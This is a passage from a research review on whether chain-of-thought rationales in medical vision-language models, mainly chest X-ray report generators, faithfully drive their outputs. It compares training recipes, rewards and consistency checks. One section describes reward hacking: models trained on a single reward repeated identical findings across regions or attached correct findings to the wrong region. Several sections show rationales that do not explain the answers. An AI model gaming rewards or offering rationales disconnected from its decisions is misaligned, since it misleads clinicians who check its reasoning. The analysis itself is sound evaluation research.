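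Their explanation fits the formula above. The questions contained cues that gave the answer away, so the student could answer without the rationale, and many rationales contained little information about the answer. In a sample of 100 written by GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% failed to justify the answer. When H(Y | X) is already low and r is vague, reading r can reduce the loss only slightly.

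Wang and colleagues changed both the teacher and the student. When writing a rationale, the teacher favours words that become more likely when it is given the correct answer instead of a wrong or empty one, which ties the rationale more closely to the answer. Students trained on these rationales were more sensitive to scrambling than students trained on the same teacher's ordinary output. This supports the idea that students depend more on rationales that reveal more about the answer.

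The change to the student adds the requirement that is missing from the ordinary loss. The teacher writes a rationale r′ for a wrong answer y′, and training adds the term

L_counterfactual = − log P(y′ | x, r′)

where x is now the question. The student meets the same question with two different rationales and has to give two different answers, so it can't succeed from the question alone. This made the students more faithful at little cost in accuracy. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their rationales, and the extra term reduced that problem too.

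In radiology, the equivalent would be to pair an X-ray that shows clear pleural spaces with a rationale describing fluid, and train the model to report fluid. This would make the report depend on the rationale, but it would also train the model to disregard the image, so developers might reasonably hesitate to do it.

Another approach is to also train student models to repair faulty rationales. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025), students trained this way answer more accurately than students with standard training. The paper takes this as a sign that they use their reasoning more, but higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of that. Some training recipes allow the rationale and answer to disagree. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), whose baselines include STaR-style rationalisation, every training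 example ends with the correct answer, even if its reasoning reaches a different one. Such mismatches teach the student that its answer need not follow from its reasoning.

Radiology rationales are probably closer to the copying case than to the commonsense questions. A report has dozens of details that a model can't guess from the image, and the rationale usually repeats them. How far this holds depends on who wrote the rationales and what sources they used.

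### What the writer saw

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) recommends that anyone who generates reasoning from known answers also check its correctness and have people evaluate it. Medical datasets take their reasoning from widely different sources. *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) draws on figures and text from biomedical articles, while *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of radiologists thinking aloud.

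| Source of rationales | Writer | What the writer had | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagCoT | Vision-language model | X-ray and human report | A larger model, against the report |
| *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* | Language model (DeepSeek) | Human report, no image | A filter for anomalous text |
| Baghbanzadeh and colleagues | Medical vision-language model, then gpt-5-mini | Image, article text and correct answer | gpt-5; one internist for 100 cases |
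| Sharma and colleagues | 501 radiologists and trainees | X-ray, plus the human report after about two minutes | 20 senior radiologists |

The five-stage rationales in *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* cover reports from CheXpert Plus, MIMIC-CXR and IU X-Ray. The prompt includes "consolidation seen in right lung" as an example of a description that is too brief, followed by an improved version that describes a wedge-shaped consolidation with air bronchograms (air-filled airways visible against dense lung) and loss of volume. The language model writing the rationale has not seen the image, so if the report doesn't mention these details, the model can only supply what such cases usually look like.

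The student learns to do this too. In one example, the radiologist reported no pleural effusions, and the student's rationale explains that the costophrenic angles are sharp. The angles may well be sharp in the image, but a teacher without the image would have taught the student to write this whether or not they were. The same rationale describes surgical wires as "unchanged from prior studies", although the model's input is a single X-ray.

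The developers use a separate disease classifier to link the rationale to the image. For each disease, the classifier maps the areas that most affect its prediction. The developers then insert the numbers of the highest-scoring patches into the rationale, usually up to 12 per disease. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels. The patches show what influenced the classifier, which may not be what influenced the radiologist or the student.

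The student, MambaXray-PRB, also differs from DiagCoT in its loss. In the equations, the report loss depends only on the image, the prompt and the earlier words of the report. In the experiments, one prompt produces the rationale and another the report. The loss is therefore − log P(r | x) − log P(y | x), the version in which the two skills are separate, although the overview describes reasoning and report as one continuous output.

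Even so, training on rationales improved the reports. On CheXpert Plus, F1 for clinical findings (a score that balances missed findings against false ones) rose from 0.273 to 0.278 with text rationales and to 0.303 with patch numbers added. BLEU-4 rose from 0.105 to 0.108. The language model stayed frozen, and both tasks adjusted the image encoder and the connector. Learning to write rationales apparently improved how the model encodes images, which improved the reports even though the model did not use the rationale text to write them. Better reports after training on rationales are therefore poor evidence that the reports rely on them.

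The larger version gained less over its predecessor, which had no rationales. F1 rose from 0.335 to 0.338 on CheXpert Plus and from 0.340 to 0.348 on MIMIC-CXR, but BLEU-4 fell from 0.112 to 0.109 and from 0.133 to 0.115 on the same datasets, respectively. More reasoning text didn't consistently help either. The smaller model's F1 was 0.300, 0.293 and 0.297 with limits of 300, 500 and 700 tokens. The developers describe the rationales as "auxiliary supervision rather than definitive clinical reasoning".

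OPENMEDREASON gives the models that write its rationales better evidence. Its core is 196,000 closed-form questions, most of them multiple choice, about figures in published articles. It contains no full radiology reports. One model drafts a rationale from the image, the caption, the passages that discuss the figure, the question and the correct answer. A second removes unsupported statements and puts the rest in a fixed order: image type, visual evidence, interpretation and answer. A third discards rationales that go beyond the source or fail to justify the answer. The internist judged the answer correct and the reasoning true to the image and its context in all 100 sampled cases. This is good evidence about the quality of the teachers' text, although it comes from only one reviewer, and the review did not test how a student model uses that text.

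Baghbanzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these rationales and about 250,000 further examples from existing datasets. Average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions rose from 49.6% to 58.8%, and GRPO then raised it to about 60%. Fine-tuning without the article-based examples reached 53.3%. More than three quarters of that 5.5-point difference comes from the team's own benchmark, which draws on the same source as the training data. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same questions without rationales, so the extra questions could account for much of the gain.

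The team then replaced every image in the benchmark with a blank one. The trained model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 58.9%, and its reasoning score, which measures how many points from a reference rationale it covers correctly, fell from 77.8 to 54.3 out of 100. The images therefore mattered, but without them the model still answered most questions correctly and gave medical reasoning that earned substantial credit.

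### Radiologists thinking aloud

CheXthought comes closest to recording reasoning as it happens. Sharma and colleagues built a browser-based viewer in which annotators talked through an X-ray while dragging the cursor over the areas they were considering. The software transcribed their speech and linked each passage to the cursor's position. Annotators followed a template covering the main parts of clinical reasoning and corrected the transcript before submitting it.

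The collection holds 103,592 rationales and 6,609,082 cursor coordinates for 50,312 X-rays from CheXpert Plus. Each image had between 2 and 36 readers. The median rationale has 117 words and 66 coordinates and took 5.3 minutes. The 501 annotators, who worked in 71 countries, were 222 senior radiologists, 47 fellows and 232 residents. The senior radiologists produced about a third of the rationales.

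However, these rationales are not fully independent of the original report. The report became available in a side panel after about two minutes, to mirror the way radiologists form an impression before consulting other sources. Three quarters of the rationales took longer than 2.5 minutes, so annotators could have read the report before finishing most of them. Some seem to have done so, since comparisons with earlier images appear in 84.1% of the rationales, but only about 60% of the examinations have an earlier one from the same patient in the collection. Some of the excess may be stock wording such as "stable", and some probably came from the report.

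The annotators certainly didn't just transcribe the reports, since their rationales mention 82.5% of the pleural effusions in the reports but only 55.4% of the pneumothorax cases and 37.4% of the pneumonia cases. Agreement between readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for effusion and 0.30 for pneumonia. Readers also explained the same image in quite different words, with an average similarity score of 0.35. A student model trained on such data has to learn a range of acceptable rationales for each image.

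The recordings preserve details that a finished report condenses. Annotators hedged in 44.2% of rationales for good-quality images and 84.1% of those for poor ones. Their cursor paths fell into three groups of roughly equal size. Annotators who covered the image broadly matched the report's findings in 78.2% of cases, compared with 68.3% for those who stayed in a narrow central area.

Three senior radiologists who had not taken part then rated rationales for 300 X-rays without knowing who had written them. Human-written rationales averaged 4.81 out of 5, compared with 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. The largest gaps were in factual accuracy and in locating findings. However, the comparison favored the human annotators, because they had access to the report as well as the image, while the models received only the image.

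### More faithful or better informed?

Sharma and colleagues trained versions of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the same images with different kinds of text. They tested how well each version classified 600 X-rays from two other collections. In a separate test on 300 X-rays, they blacked out the region that showed a finding and counted how often a model still reported the finding.

| Training text | Accuracy | F1 | Finding still reported after blacking out |
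|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 6.8% | 19.6% |
| Human reports | 50.5% | 51.1% | not reported |
| Rationales by GPT 5.2 | 25.0% | 18.5% | not reported |
| Human rationales | 52.3% | 50.7% | 6% |
| Human rationales and coordinates | 62.7% | 59.3% | 4% |

Students trained on human rationales did far better than those trained on rationales by GPT 5.2. This could be because radiologists reason better or because their rationales contained fewer wrong findings. GPT 5.2 apparently worked from the images alone, and a student trained on wrong findings learns to repeat them. Comparing human rationales with reports is more informative because radiologists wrote both, and in this comparison the advantage almost disappears. On one collection, students trained on human rationales without coordinates were 6.6 points more accurate than students trained on reports, and on the other they were 3.0 points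 less accurate.

The test with blacked-out regions suggests that the students trained on human rationales relied more on the relevant part of the image than the untrained model did. But there is no result for the student trained on reports, so the improvement could come from any training on chest X-rays. The test also doesn't show whether the image affected the output through the rationale. When the team supplied no image, every model they tested still described findings.

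The loss is computed the same way whether a person or a machine wrote r. A radiologist's rationale can give the student better information, because it describes signs that someone actually saw. Whether the student relies on the rationale depends on how much the text reveals about the answer. In SCOTT, the student whose answers barely depended on its rationales had been trained on human-written ones.

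The cursor coordinates allow a rare comparison between what a student writes and which parts of the image affect its output. Adding them to the training data raised accuracy by 10 points, and radiologists gave the student higher marks for locating findings (4.33 against 4.00 on one collection, 4.26 against 3.84 on the other). The evaluation also compared the radiologists' cursor paths with maps from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image most affect a model's output. The average correlation was 0.083 without the coordinates and −0.004 with them. Grad-CAM is an imperfect guide to what a network uses, but by this measure the student learned to describe where a radiologist would look without relying on those areas itself.

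## Training comparisons: models with and without supervised reasoning

Developers can measure the value of supervised reasoning by training two models, only one of them on rationales, and comparing their outputs. If the starting model, cases, amount of training and trainable parts all match, a difference in quality is an effect of the rationales. The comparison can't show whether a rationale describes what drove the output. Training on rationales could improve both Model A, which bases its statement about effusion on its rationale, and Model B, which uses the image once for the rationale and again for the statement.

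The reasoning text may help a model as it writes the report. Or learning to write that text may simply make the model better at reading images, as seems to have happened with MambaXray-PRB.

BoxMed-RL, a two-billion-parameter report generator, is a similar case. In *Reason Like a Radiologist*, Jing, Lee and colleagues (2025) first trained it on short chains that lead from a finding to a disease category and an anatomical region. They then rewarded it, using GRPO, for drawing accurate boxes. Finally, they froze these weights and trained a small adapter to write reports. The adapter was trained to predict each word from the image and the earlier words of the report, with no rationale in between.

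On MIMIC-CXR, BoxMed-RL's F1 for 14 categories of finding was 0.393 with the adapter alone, 0.398 after adding the reasoning chains, 0.406 after adding the box training instead, and 0.412 with both. The versions with more stages also had more training, so these small gains may not come from the content of the chains. If the system runs as its loss implies, the reasoning a clinician reads plays no part in writing the report.

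### A rationale made of boxes

Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, put the rationale back before the report and made it easier to check by tying each finding to a place in the image. They used Chest ImaGenome, which links phrases from MIMIC-CXR reports to boxes around 38 anatomical regions. Each entry in a rationale names a region, gives the coordinates of its box and describes the finding there. The phrases come from the human report, so these rationales are also answer-conditioned.

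The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, on 120,000 pairs of images and reports without rationales. They then ran a second round of supervised fine-tuning on 13,000 examples with rationales, and a final round of GRPO on 74,000 examples. The main score, RadGraph-F1, was reported from 0 to 100 and compares the clinical entities and relations in a generated report with those in the human-written one.

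| After this stage | RadGraph-F1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reports | 16.9 | 22.0 |
| SFT on rationales and reports | 20.4 | 14.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.9 | 23.4 |

In the second stage, the reports became more clinically accurate, but their wording moved further from the radiologists'. Musinguzi and colleagues attribute the fall in BLEU-2 to shorter reports, which BLEU penalises. DiagCoT's ablation relied on BLEU, so it could not have shown clinical accuracy rising while similarity in wording fell.

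The 3.5-point gain in RadGraph-F1 may come from the rationales or from the extra training in the second stage. The team did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same 13,000 cases without rationales.

### How the reward works

During reinforcement learning, an output earns nothing unless it has the right format, including a box for every region it names. If it passes, its rationale earns

R = R_spatial + 1[IoU > 0.25] · R_factual

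IoU, the score that mIoU averages, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. R_spatial is the mean IoU over all regions in the reference, with regions the model leaves out counted as zero. R_factual is the RadGraph-F1 of the finding described for a region. The term in square brackets equals 1 when the region's IoU is above 0.25 and 0 otherwise, so a description counts only if its box is roughly in the right place.

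Suppose the true box around the left costophrenic angle measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the model draws a box of the same size 40 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 6,000 pixels and together cover 14,000, so the IoU is 0.43 and the region passes the gate. If the description, "small pleural effusion", scores 0.80 against the reference, the region contributes 0.43 + 0.80 = 1.23.

With the box 70 pixels off, the overlap is 3,000 pixels out of a combined area of 17,000, and the IoU is 0.18. The gate closes, so the region contributes only 0.18 even if the description is perfect. A completely wrong description in the first box would contribute 0.43, more than twice as much. The gate is still fairly easy to pass, since two boxes of equal size need to share just over 40% of their area.

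Musinguzi and colleagues tried other thresholds on a quarter of the reinforcement-learning data and scored the results on the validation set. A threshold of 0.25 gave a RadGraph-F1 of 23.7, while 0.5 gave 20.2. They attributed the drop to too few outputs earning the factual reward early in training.

### Right box, wrong sentence

The same reduced set-up produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model trained with only the spatial reward placed its boxes well but wrote identical findings for different regions. When trained with only the factual reward, it could get credit for a correct finding attached to the wrong region.

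| Rewards for the rationale | RadGraph-F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Spatial only | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| Factual only | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Both, with the gate | 23.7 | 7.9 |

On RadGraph-F1, each reward on its own did slightly worse than no reward, but the gaps are below one point and could be due to chance. All five published scores for the factual-only version are also identical to those of a version with both rewards and a threshold of zero. Both sets of scores may come from one training run. If so, that run can't be evidence both that the factual reward fails alone and that the gate is necessary. The full reward's 2.5-point lead over no reward is more reliable, though it also comes from a small experiment.

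The duplicated findings matter for transparency because this kind of rationale looks easy to check. A radiologist who saw that the box for the left lung was correctly placed might reasonably assume that the sentence beside it described what was inside, even though the model had written the same sentence beside several other boxes. The opposite failure is a true sentence beside a box that shows something else. To catch either failure, a reader has to compare each sentence with the contents of its box.

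Even a rationale that passes this comparison may have no influence on the report. In one example, the rationale records an effusion on each side, and the report describes "bilateral pleural effusions" that are more prominent on the right. Musinguzi and colleagues interpret this as the model reasoning over the regions instead of transcribing them, but a model like B could have written the same sentence directly from the image.

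### Rewarding the rationale or the report

Musinguzi and colleagues also varied which part of the output earned the reward. RadGraph-F1 was 21.0 when they rewarded only the final report, 23.2 when they rewarded only the rationale, and 27.9 when they rewarded both. The formula above has no term for the final report, and they do not publish the one they used in this comparison. The order was different on measures of wording. BLEU-2 was 23.2 with the report reward and 22.1 with the rationale reward.

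The study's best hint that reports depend on the rationale comes from the model rewarded only for its rationale. Its reports scored higher than the second stage's 20.4. They also tended to mention a left effusion and a right effusion in separate sentences, as the rationale does, where a radiologist would write "bilateral". This suggests that the model copied from its rationale. Better image reading could also explain the higher score, but it would not explain the style as easily.

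However, every version in the study started reinforcement learning from the model already trained to write rationales, and every version kept the rationale. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 20.4 to 27.9 required written reasoning. Reinforcement learning might have improved the first-stage model, which wrote reports directly, nearly as much.

### Reinforcement learning without a rationale

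*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a three-billion-parameter model that writes no rationale. After SFT, the model's F1 for clinical findings on MIMIC-CXR was 0.385. GRPO raised this to 0.507, and a variant that gives more weight to diagnostically important words reached 0.516. The same automatic classifier supplied both the reward and the score, which inflates the result. The GRPO stage also trained the language model, which had been frozen during SFT. Still, the gain is large, and the model achieved it without written reasoning.

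Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, compared versions of the same model with and without supervised reasoning, which Musinguzi and colleagues did not do. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on more than a million chest X-ray examples to produce RadVLM. They then taught one version to reason, using about 28,000 rationales that a much larger model had written when given the image and the correct answer. They trained both versions with the same GRPO procedure, with a reward calculated only from the final answer. For reports, the reward was RadCliQ, which combines several measures to approximate radiologists' judgement. The team repeated the experiment on two general-purpose versions of Qwen3-VL without the chest X-ray training.

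| Model | Full reports: RadGraph-F1 | Locating abnormalities: mAP |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM, SFT only | 19.0 | 44.2 |
| RadVLM + GRPO, no rationale | 25.8 | 45.9 |
| RadVLM + GRPO, with rationale | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-VL + GRPO, no rationale | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL + GRPO, with rationale | 21.0 | 27.6 |

The last column shows mean average precision, which counts a box as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5. Reinforcement learning raised RadVLM's score on full reports by nearly seven points, with or without a rationale. The rationale usually lowered localisation scores, although the reasoning version of RadVLM did slightly better at locating normal anatomy (84.9 against 84.5).

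Gundersen and colleagues suggest several explanations for why reasoning didn't help. The rationales may contain little that is useful for these tasks, the extra SFT may have damaged the model, or the model may need to process the image again while it reasons. They also tried rationales written without the correct answer, so conditioning on the answer is probably not the whole explanation.

Their result also casts doubt on the 21.0 that Musinguzi and colleagues obtained by rewarding only the final report. Gundersen and colleagues also rewarded only the final report, but reached almost 26 from the same base model. The choice of reward may explain part of the difference. When they used RadGraph-F1 as the sole reward, the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93 and the score reached only 20.1. A poor reward for the report would make rewarding the rationale look more valuable than it is.

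Musinguzi and colleagues reasonably counter that reasoning doesn't help when nothing checks it, and the reward in the RadVLM experiment did not depend on the rationale's content. Their model scores 27.9, about two points above either version of RadVLM. Four other models have identical scores in the two papers, so the figures appear to be on the same scale. But the two teams used different training data and different rewards, so the two-point lead can't be attributed to the rationale.

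A fairer test would teach a model the same boxes and regional findings as a separate task, then have it write reports without them in the context. If those reports were just as good, the benefit would come from the annotations, and a written rationale would be only one way of teaching them.

### Steps written by experts

The evidence on classification is more favourable to reasoning. For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), three doctors annotated about 12,000 MRI slices showing no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. For each slice, they drew boxes around the relevant regions, described the abnormalities and graded them on standard scales. The diagnosis is the fourth and final step. The dataset took about 2,100 hours of expert work.

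The team fine-tuned five models on the diagnosis alone, then fine-tuned the same models on all four steps.

| Model | Accuracy, diagnosis only | Accuracy, expert steps |
|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | 49.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| MedGemma | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% |

All five models improved, and the three medical models improved most. But the 1,542 test slices come from only nine patients, and slices of the same brain resemble each other, so differences of a few points could depend on one or two patients.

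A third version was trained on rationales and boxes that GPT-4.1 had produced after being given the correct diagnosis. Le-Duc and colleagues report that the medical models scored 4 to 5 points higher when trained on the expert steps than on GPT-4.1's output, which implies that GPT-4.1's rationales also beat training on the diagnosis alone. Yet ExGra-Med's boxes were almost useless after training on GPT-4.1's output, with an mIoU of 4.3%, compared with 25.3% after training on the expert steps, so rationales can apparently improve a model's accuracy even when they teach it to mark the wrong region.

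Le-Duc and colleagues then gave ExGra-Med some of the correct steps at test time and let it complete the rest. Correct box coordinates raised its accuracy by about 2 points, to 62%. Correct boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%. These results are better evidence than any of the accuracy comparisons that the diagnosis depends on the text before it, because only that text changed while the image stayed the same. They also suggest that the descriptions come close to stating the diagnosis, which is when copying from them would improve accuracy most.

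The coordinates had much less effect. When the team drew the correct boxes on the image instead of supplying them as numbers, accuracy was 73% rather than 62%. The location was useful, but the model made little use of it in the form it had learned to write. The coordinates were therefore the easiest step for a reader to check but had the least influence on the answer. An extra loss that ties the description to the image tokens inside the box raised ExGra-Med's ordinary accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%.

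*ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extracted reasoning steps from routine chest X-ray reports and used them for process supervision, which trains a model on its intermediate steps as well as its answer. The paper's benchmark has 59,000 questions and 301,000 steps. Its metric, RadRScore, measures how factual, complete and effective the reasoning is.

| ChestX-Reasoner compared with | Gain in reasoning score | Gain in answer accuracy |
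|---|---|---|
| Its own base model | 18% | 27% |
| Best other medical model | 16% | 3.3% |
| Best general-purpose model | 8.5% | 24% |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of supervising the reasoning steps, because the other models learned from different data and the base model had none of the additional training. ChestX-Reasoner scored far higher on reasoning than the best competing medical model but answered only slightly more accurately, so a large lead in reasoning score doesn't always bring a similar lead in accuracy.

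### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Prompting studies, which don't change a model's weights, often find that written reasoning hurts performance on short medical questions. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) compares step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on several clinical benchmarks and finds that reasoning often lowered accuracy in general-purpose, medical and closed commercial models. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) reports more mixed results. Most models did worse when they reasoned first, and Qwen2.5 lost accuracy on colon pathology, retinal images and endoscopy. But Llama 3.2 improved on colon pathology and Gemma 3 on endoscopy.

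*MedProb* (2026) offers one explanation. It uses linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's internal activations before the model has written anything. In some cases, the probes predicted the right answer, but the model then reached a wrong one through its written reasoning. One model correctly described a specimen's lobulated shape and cartilage-like colour, based a false diagnosis on them and wrongly answered "yes".

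A rationale that leads a model to the wrong answer has at least influenced the answer, so neither lower nor higher accuracy shows whether a rationale is faithful. The probe's success doesn't prove that the model would have answered correctly without reasoning, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

The training comparison in *VITAL* (2026) also had mixed results. Li, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 61,000 examples covering nine types of medical image, training one version to answer directly and another to write a rationale first. They tested both on held-out questions from the training sources, yes-or-no questions from the public VQA-RAD collection, and 1,000 private questions about brain scans.

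| Version | Training sources | VQA-RAD | Private brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.0% | 67.6% | 52.6% |
| Direct answer | 45.5% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Written rationale | 67.9% | 62.5% | 54.1% |
| VITAL | 81.1% | 74.3% | 80.5% |

Written rationales greatly improved results on familiar material but slightly worsened them on the private questions. Li and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the phrasing of the training rationales. The middle column is less certain because the direct-answer scores are identical to those of a different version described elsewhere in the paper. In another of the paper's tests, a model that answered directly scored 41.5%, 69.6% and 63.8%. By those figures, written rationales helped only on the training sources.

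### Reasoning in hidden states

VITAL itself, the last row of the table, writes no rationale. Before answering, it computes up to four hidden states, each a list of 4,096 numbers, and uses each one as the input for the next. Li and colleagues argue that words convey details such as a lesion's texture poorly and are slow to generate. VITAL answers in 0.35 seconds, compared with 20.6 seconds for the version that writes rationales.

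Hidden states trained only on the final answer tended to become near copies of each other. VITAL therefore supervises each state in two further ways:

L = L_answer + L_text + 0.1 · L_visual

For L_text, a separate language model with 1.7 billion parameters has to reconstruct one sentence of a rationale from each hidden state. For L_visual, a small network has to predict, from the same state, the features that an independent medical image encoder computes for the relevant region. Accuracy on the training sources was 45.5% with neither signal, 52.3% with text alone, 67.8% with the visual signal alone and 81.1% with both. The visual signal alone therefore raised accuracy about three times as much as text alone.

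GPT-5.4 wrote the sentences. It was given the image with the relevant region shaded in red, told what the region was, and instructed to write as if it had only the plain image. These are again answer-conditioned rationales, with a filter to remove any mention of the shading.

VITAL answers questions without running its two extra networks, but a reader can reattach them afterwards. The language model turns each hidden state into a sentence, and the visual network produces a heat map of the matching parts of the image. The decoded sentences are similar to GPT-5.4's, with a ROUGE-L of 52 out of 100. The brightest point of the map falls inside the correct region in 57% of cases at the first step and 74% at the fourth, compared with about 32% without the extra supervision. The rise between steps may be partly due to a change in which questions are counted, since all 4,607 test questions have a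 first step but only 968 have a fourth.

These scores show that the hidden states contain the information that training put there, but not that the answer relies on it. A fluent language model can also turn a partial signal into a complete sentence. Li and colleagues call the decoded text and maps approximate visualisations and warn against treating them as faithful accounts of the decision. The model can still answer directly from the image. A clinician who spots an error in a decoded sentence can't correct it and let the model continue, because the sentence is never part of the model's input.

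## Checking rationales against final answers and reports

Checking consistency requires only a rationale and the answer that follows it. Luo and colleagues published one complete output for each of DiagCoT's three tasks, which makes this check possible. In the classification example, the answer is entirely correct, but the rationale is inconsistent with it on several findings.

### A correct answer that its rationale denies

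For classification, DiagCoT receives a chest X-ray and the 14 labels of the CheXpert collection. It writes a rationale, then lists the labels that apply. In the published example, it listed eight:

| Label in the answer | What the rationale contains |
|---|---|
| Edema | Increased markings in the lower lungs, typical of edema |
| Cardiomegaly | An enlarged heart |
| Support devices | A central line, a breathing tube and a feeding tube |
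| Lung opacity | No mention by name |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | The mediastinum "looks okay overall" |
| Pleural effusion | The pleural spaces "look clear", with no sign of a "big" effusion |
| Consolidation | No mention |
| Atelectasis | No mention |

The mediastinum is the space between the lungs and contains the heart. Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air, and atelectasis is the partial collapse of a lung.

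The labels for edema, cardiomegaly and support devices follow from the rationale. So does lung opacity, because CheXpert treats edema (fluid in the lungs) as a kind of opacity. CheXpert also treats an enlarged heart as a form of enlarged cardiomediastinum, which makes that label easier to defend. The effusion label is harder to explain. The rationale rules out a "big" effusion, which could still allow a small one, but the same sentence describes the pleural spaces as clear. The only possible support for consolidation or atelectasis is a remark that the lungs look "a bit compressed", and the rationale ends by ruling out any other major abnormalities.

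Yet all eight labels match the ground truth, and DiagCoT correctly left out the other six. Someone with only the rationale would probably have chosen four or five labels, so the model seems to have based the rest on something else. It may have detected the effusion in the image as it wrote the answer. It may also have learned that patients with edema, a large heart and several tubes often also have effusions and collapsed lung tissue. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DiagCoT separately for this task on CheXpert, whose labels come without rationales, which could have taught it to choose labels without relying on its rationale.

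The rationale also places the tip of the breathing tube about 35 cm above the carina, where the windpipe divides. An adult windpipe is about 11 cm long, so the figure should probably be 3.5 cm. A text-cleaning step may have removed the decimal point from the training reports. Comparing the rationale with the answer can't catch this error, because the label "support devices" is correct wherever the tube ends.

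In the localisation example, DiagCoT's rationale describes a large opacity in each lung and a smaller one in the left lower lung, but the answer contains only two boxes. The box on the left lung is tall enough that it may include the smaller opacity, though the output doesn't show whether it is supposed to. The rationale calls the coordinates "pretty clear" but gives none, so the model can't have copied the numbers in its answer from there. The two boxes are still accurate, with IoUs of about 0.94 and 0.83 with the true ones. The average on the full test set is 0.31, so this example is far better than DiagCoT's typical output.

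In the report example, DiagCoT's rationale and report don't obviously contradict each other, as both describe a normal chest. Both omit a small opacity that the radiologist noted over the lingula, a part of the left lung beside the heart, and attributed to harmless fat. The rationale also contains the sentence "This matches up with what I've seen in other reports". This isn't evidence of a cross-check, because the model had received only an image and an instruction. It probably learned the phrase from the text of its teacher, which did have a human report in its prompt.

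Three examples, one per task and chosen by the developers, are not enough to estimate how often any of these problems occurs. The clearest contradiction is in the classification example, and only one of the three examples is a full report.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The examples suggest four ways in which a rationale can fail to match the output or the image. Pleural effusion can illustrate all of them:

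| Mismatch | Rationale | Report | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No effusion | Effusion | Either |
| Unsupported finding | No mention | Effusion | Either |
| Dropped finding | Effusion | No mention | Either |
| Shared error | Effusion | Effusion | No effusion |

A reader can detect a contradiction, an unsupported finding or a dropped finding from the texts alone. To detect an error that both texts share, the reader also needs the image, or at least a trustworthy reference report.

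Contradictions and unsupported findings suggest that the model did not take the reported finding from its rationale. Dropped findings are more ambiguous, because radiologists leave minor observations out of their reports on purpose, and a model trained on those reports may do the same. A shared error could mean that the report copied the rationale, or that the model misread the image the same way twice.

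Many real mismatches are partial. The rationale and the report may both record an effusion but disagree about its size, its side, or whether it is new. A check that compares only labels will count these as agreement.

### Labels that should follow from the findings

*Aligning Findings with Diagnosis* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured unsupported findings on 2,047 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. The paper's model, HERO, writes the findings section of a radiology report between its "think" tags, then marks each of the 14 CheXpert labels as present, absent or uncertain in its answer. The prompt instructs the model to base these labels only on the findings it has just written, but the image stays in its input, so it could still label directly from the image.

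HERO's "reasoning" is therefore a report, which is the final output of most report generators. The comparison tests whether a set of labels follows from the report, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the report.

Zhao and colleagues count support over 12 disease labels. A label has support if the text describes the disease as present or possible. They define four rates:

- The unsupported diagnosis rate is the share of positive labels that have no support in the text.
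- Supported diagnosis precision is the share of positive labels that have support and are also correct.
- Supported diagnosis recall is the share of diseases in the reference that the model labels correctly and with support.
- The false-rationale rate is the share of diseases in the model's text that are absent from the reference.

| Model | Unsupported | Supported precision | Supported recall | False rationale |
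|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.1% | 59.0% | 61.1% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 0.2% | 58.0% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 1.0% | 57.4% | 41.5% | 51.6% |
| LLaVA-Next (Vicuna), fine-tuned | 49.9% | 28.2% | 23.2% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, not fine-tuned | 21.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% | 58.1% |

HERO's unsupported rate of 0.001 is very low, but LLaVA-1.5 reached 0.002 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of examples. This fits the argument that training encourages copying when the rationale reveals the answer. The program CheXbert extracted the training labels from the human-written findings, so the text completely determined the labels and training encouraged models to derive them from it.

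HERO's clearer gain is in recall, as it finds more of the diseases in the reference and describes them in its text. But its errors are nearly as common as LLaVA-1.5's. Around 40% of HERO's positive labels have support in its text but not in the reference, and about half of the diseases in its text are absent from the reference. Nearly all of its wrong diagnoses appear in both texts, so comparing the two would not catch them.

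The fine-tuned LLaVA-Next model, which uses the Vicuna language model, is the exception. Half of its positive labels have no support in its text. On 500 examinations with human-made labels, its answers were also more accurate than its findings (F1 of 0.450 versus 0.362). Its answers apparently used information missing from its text, as DiagCoT's did in the classification example.

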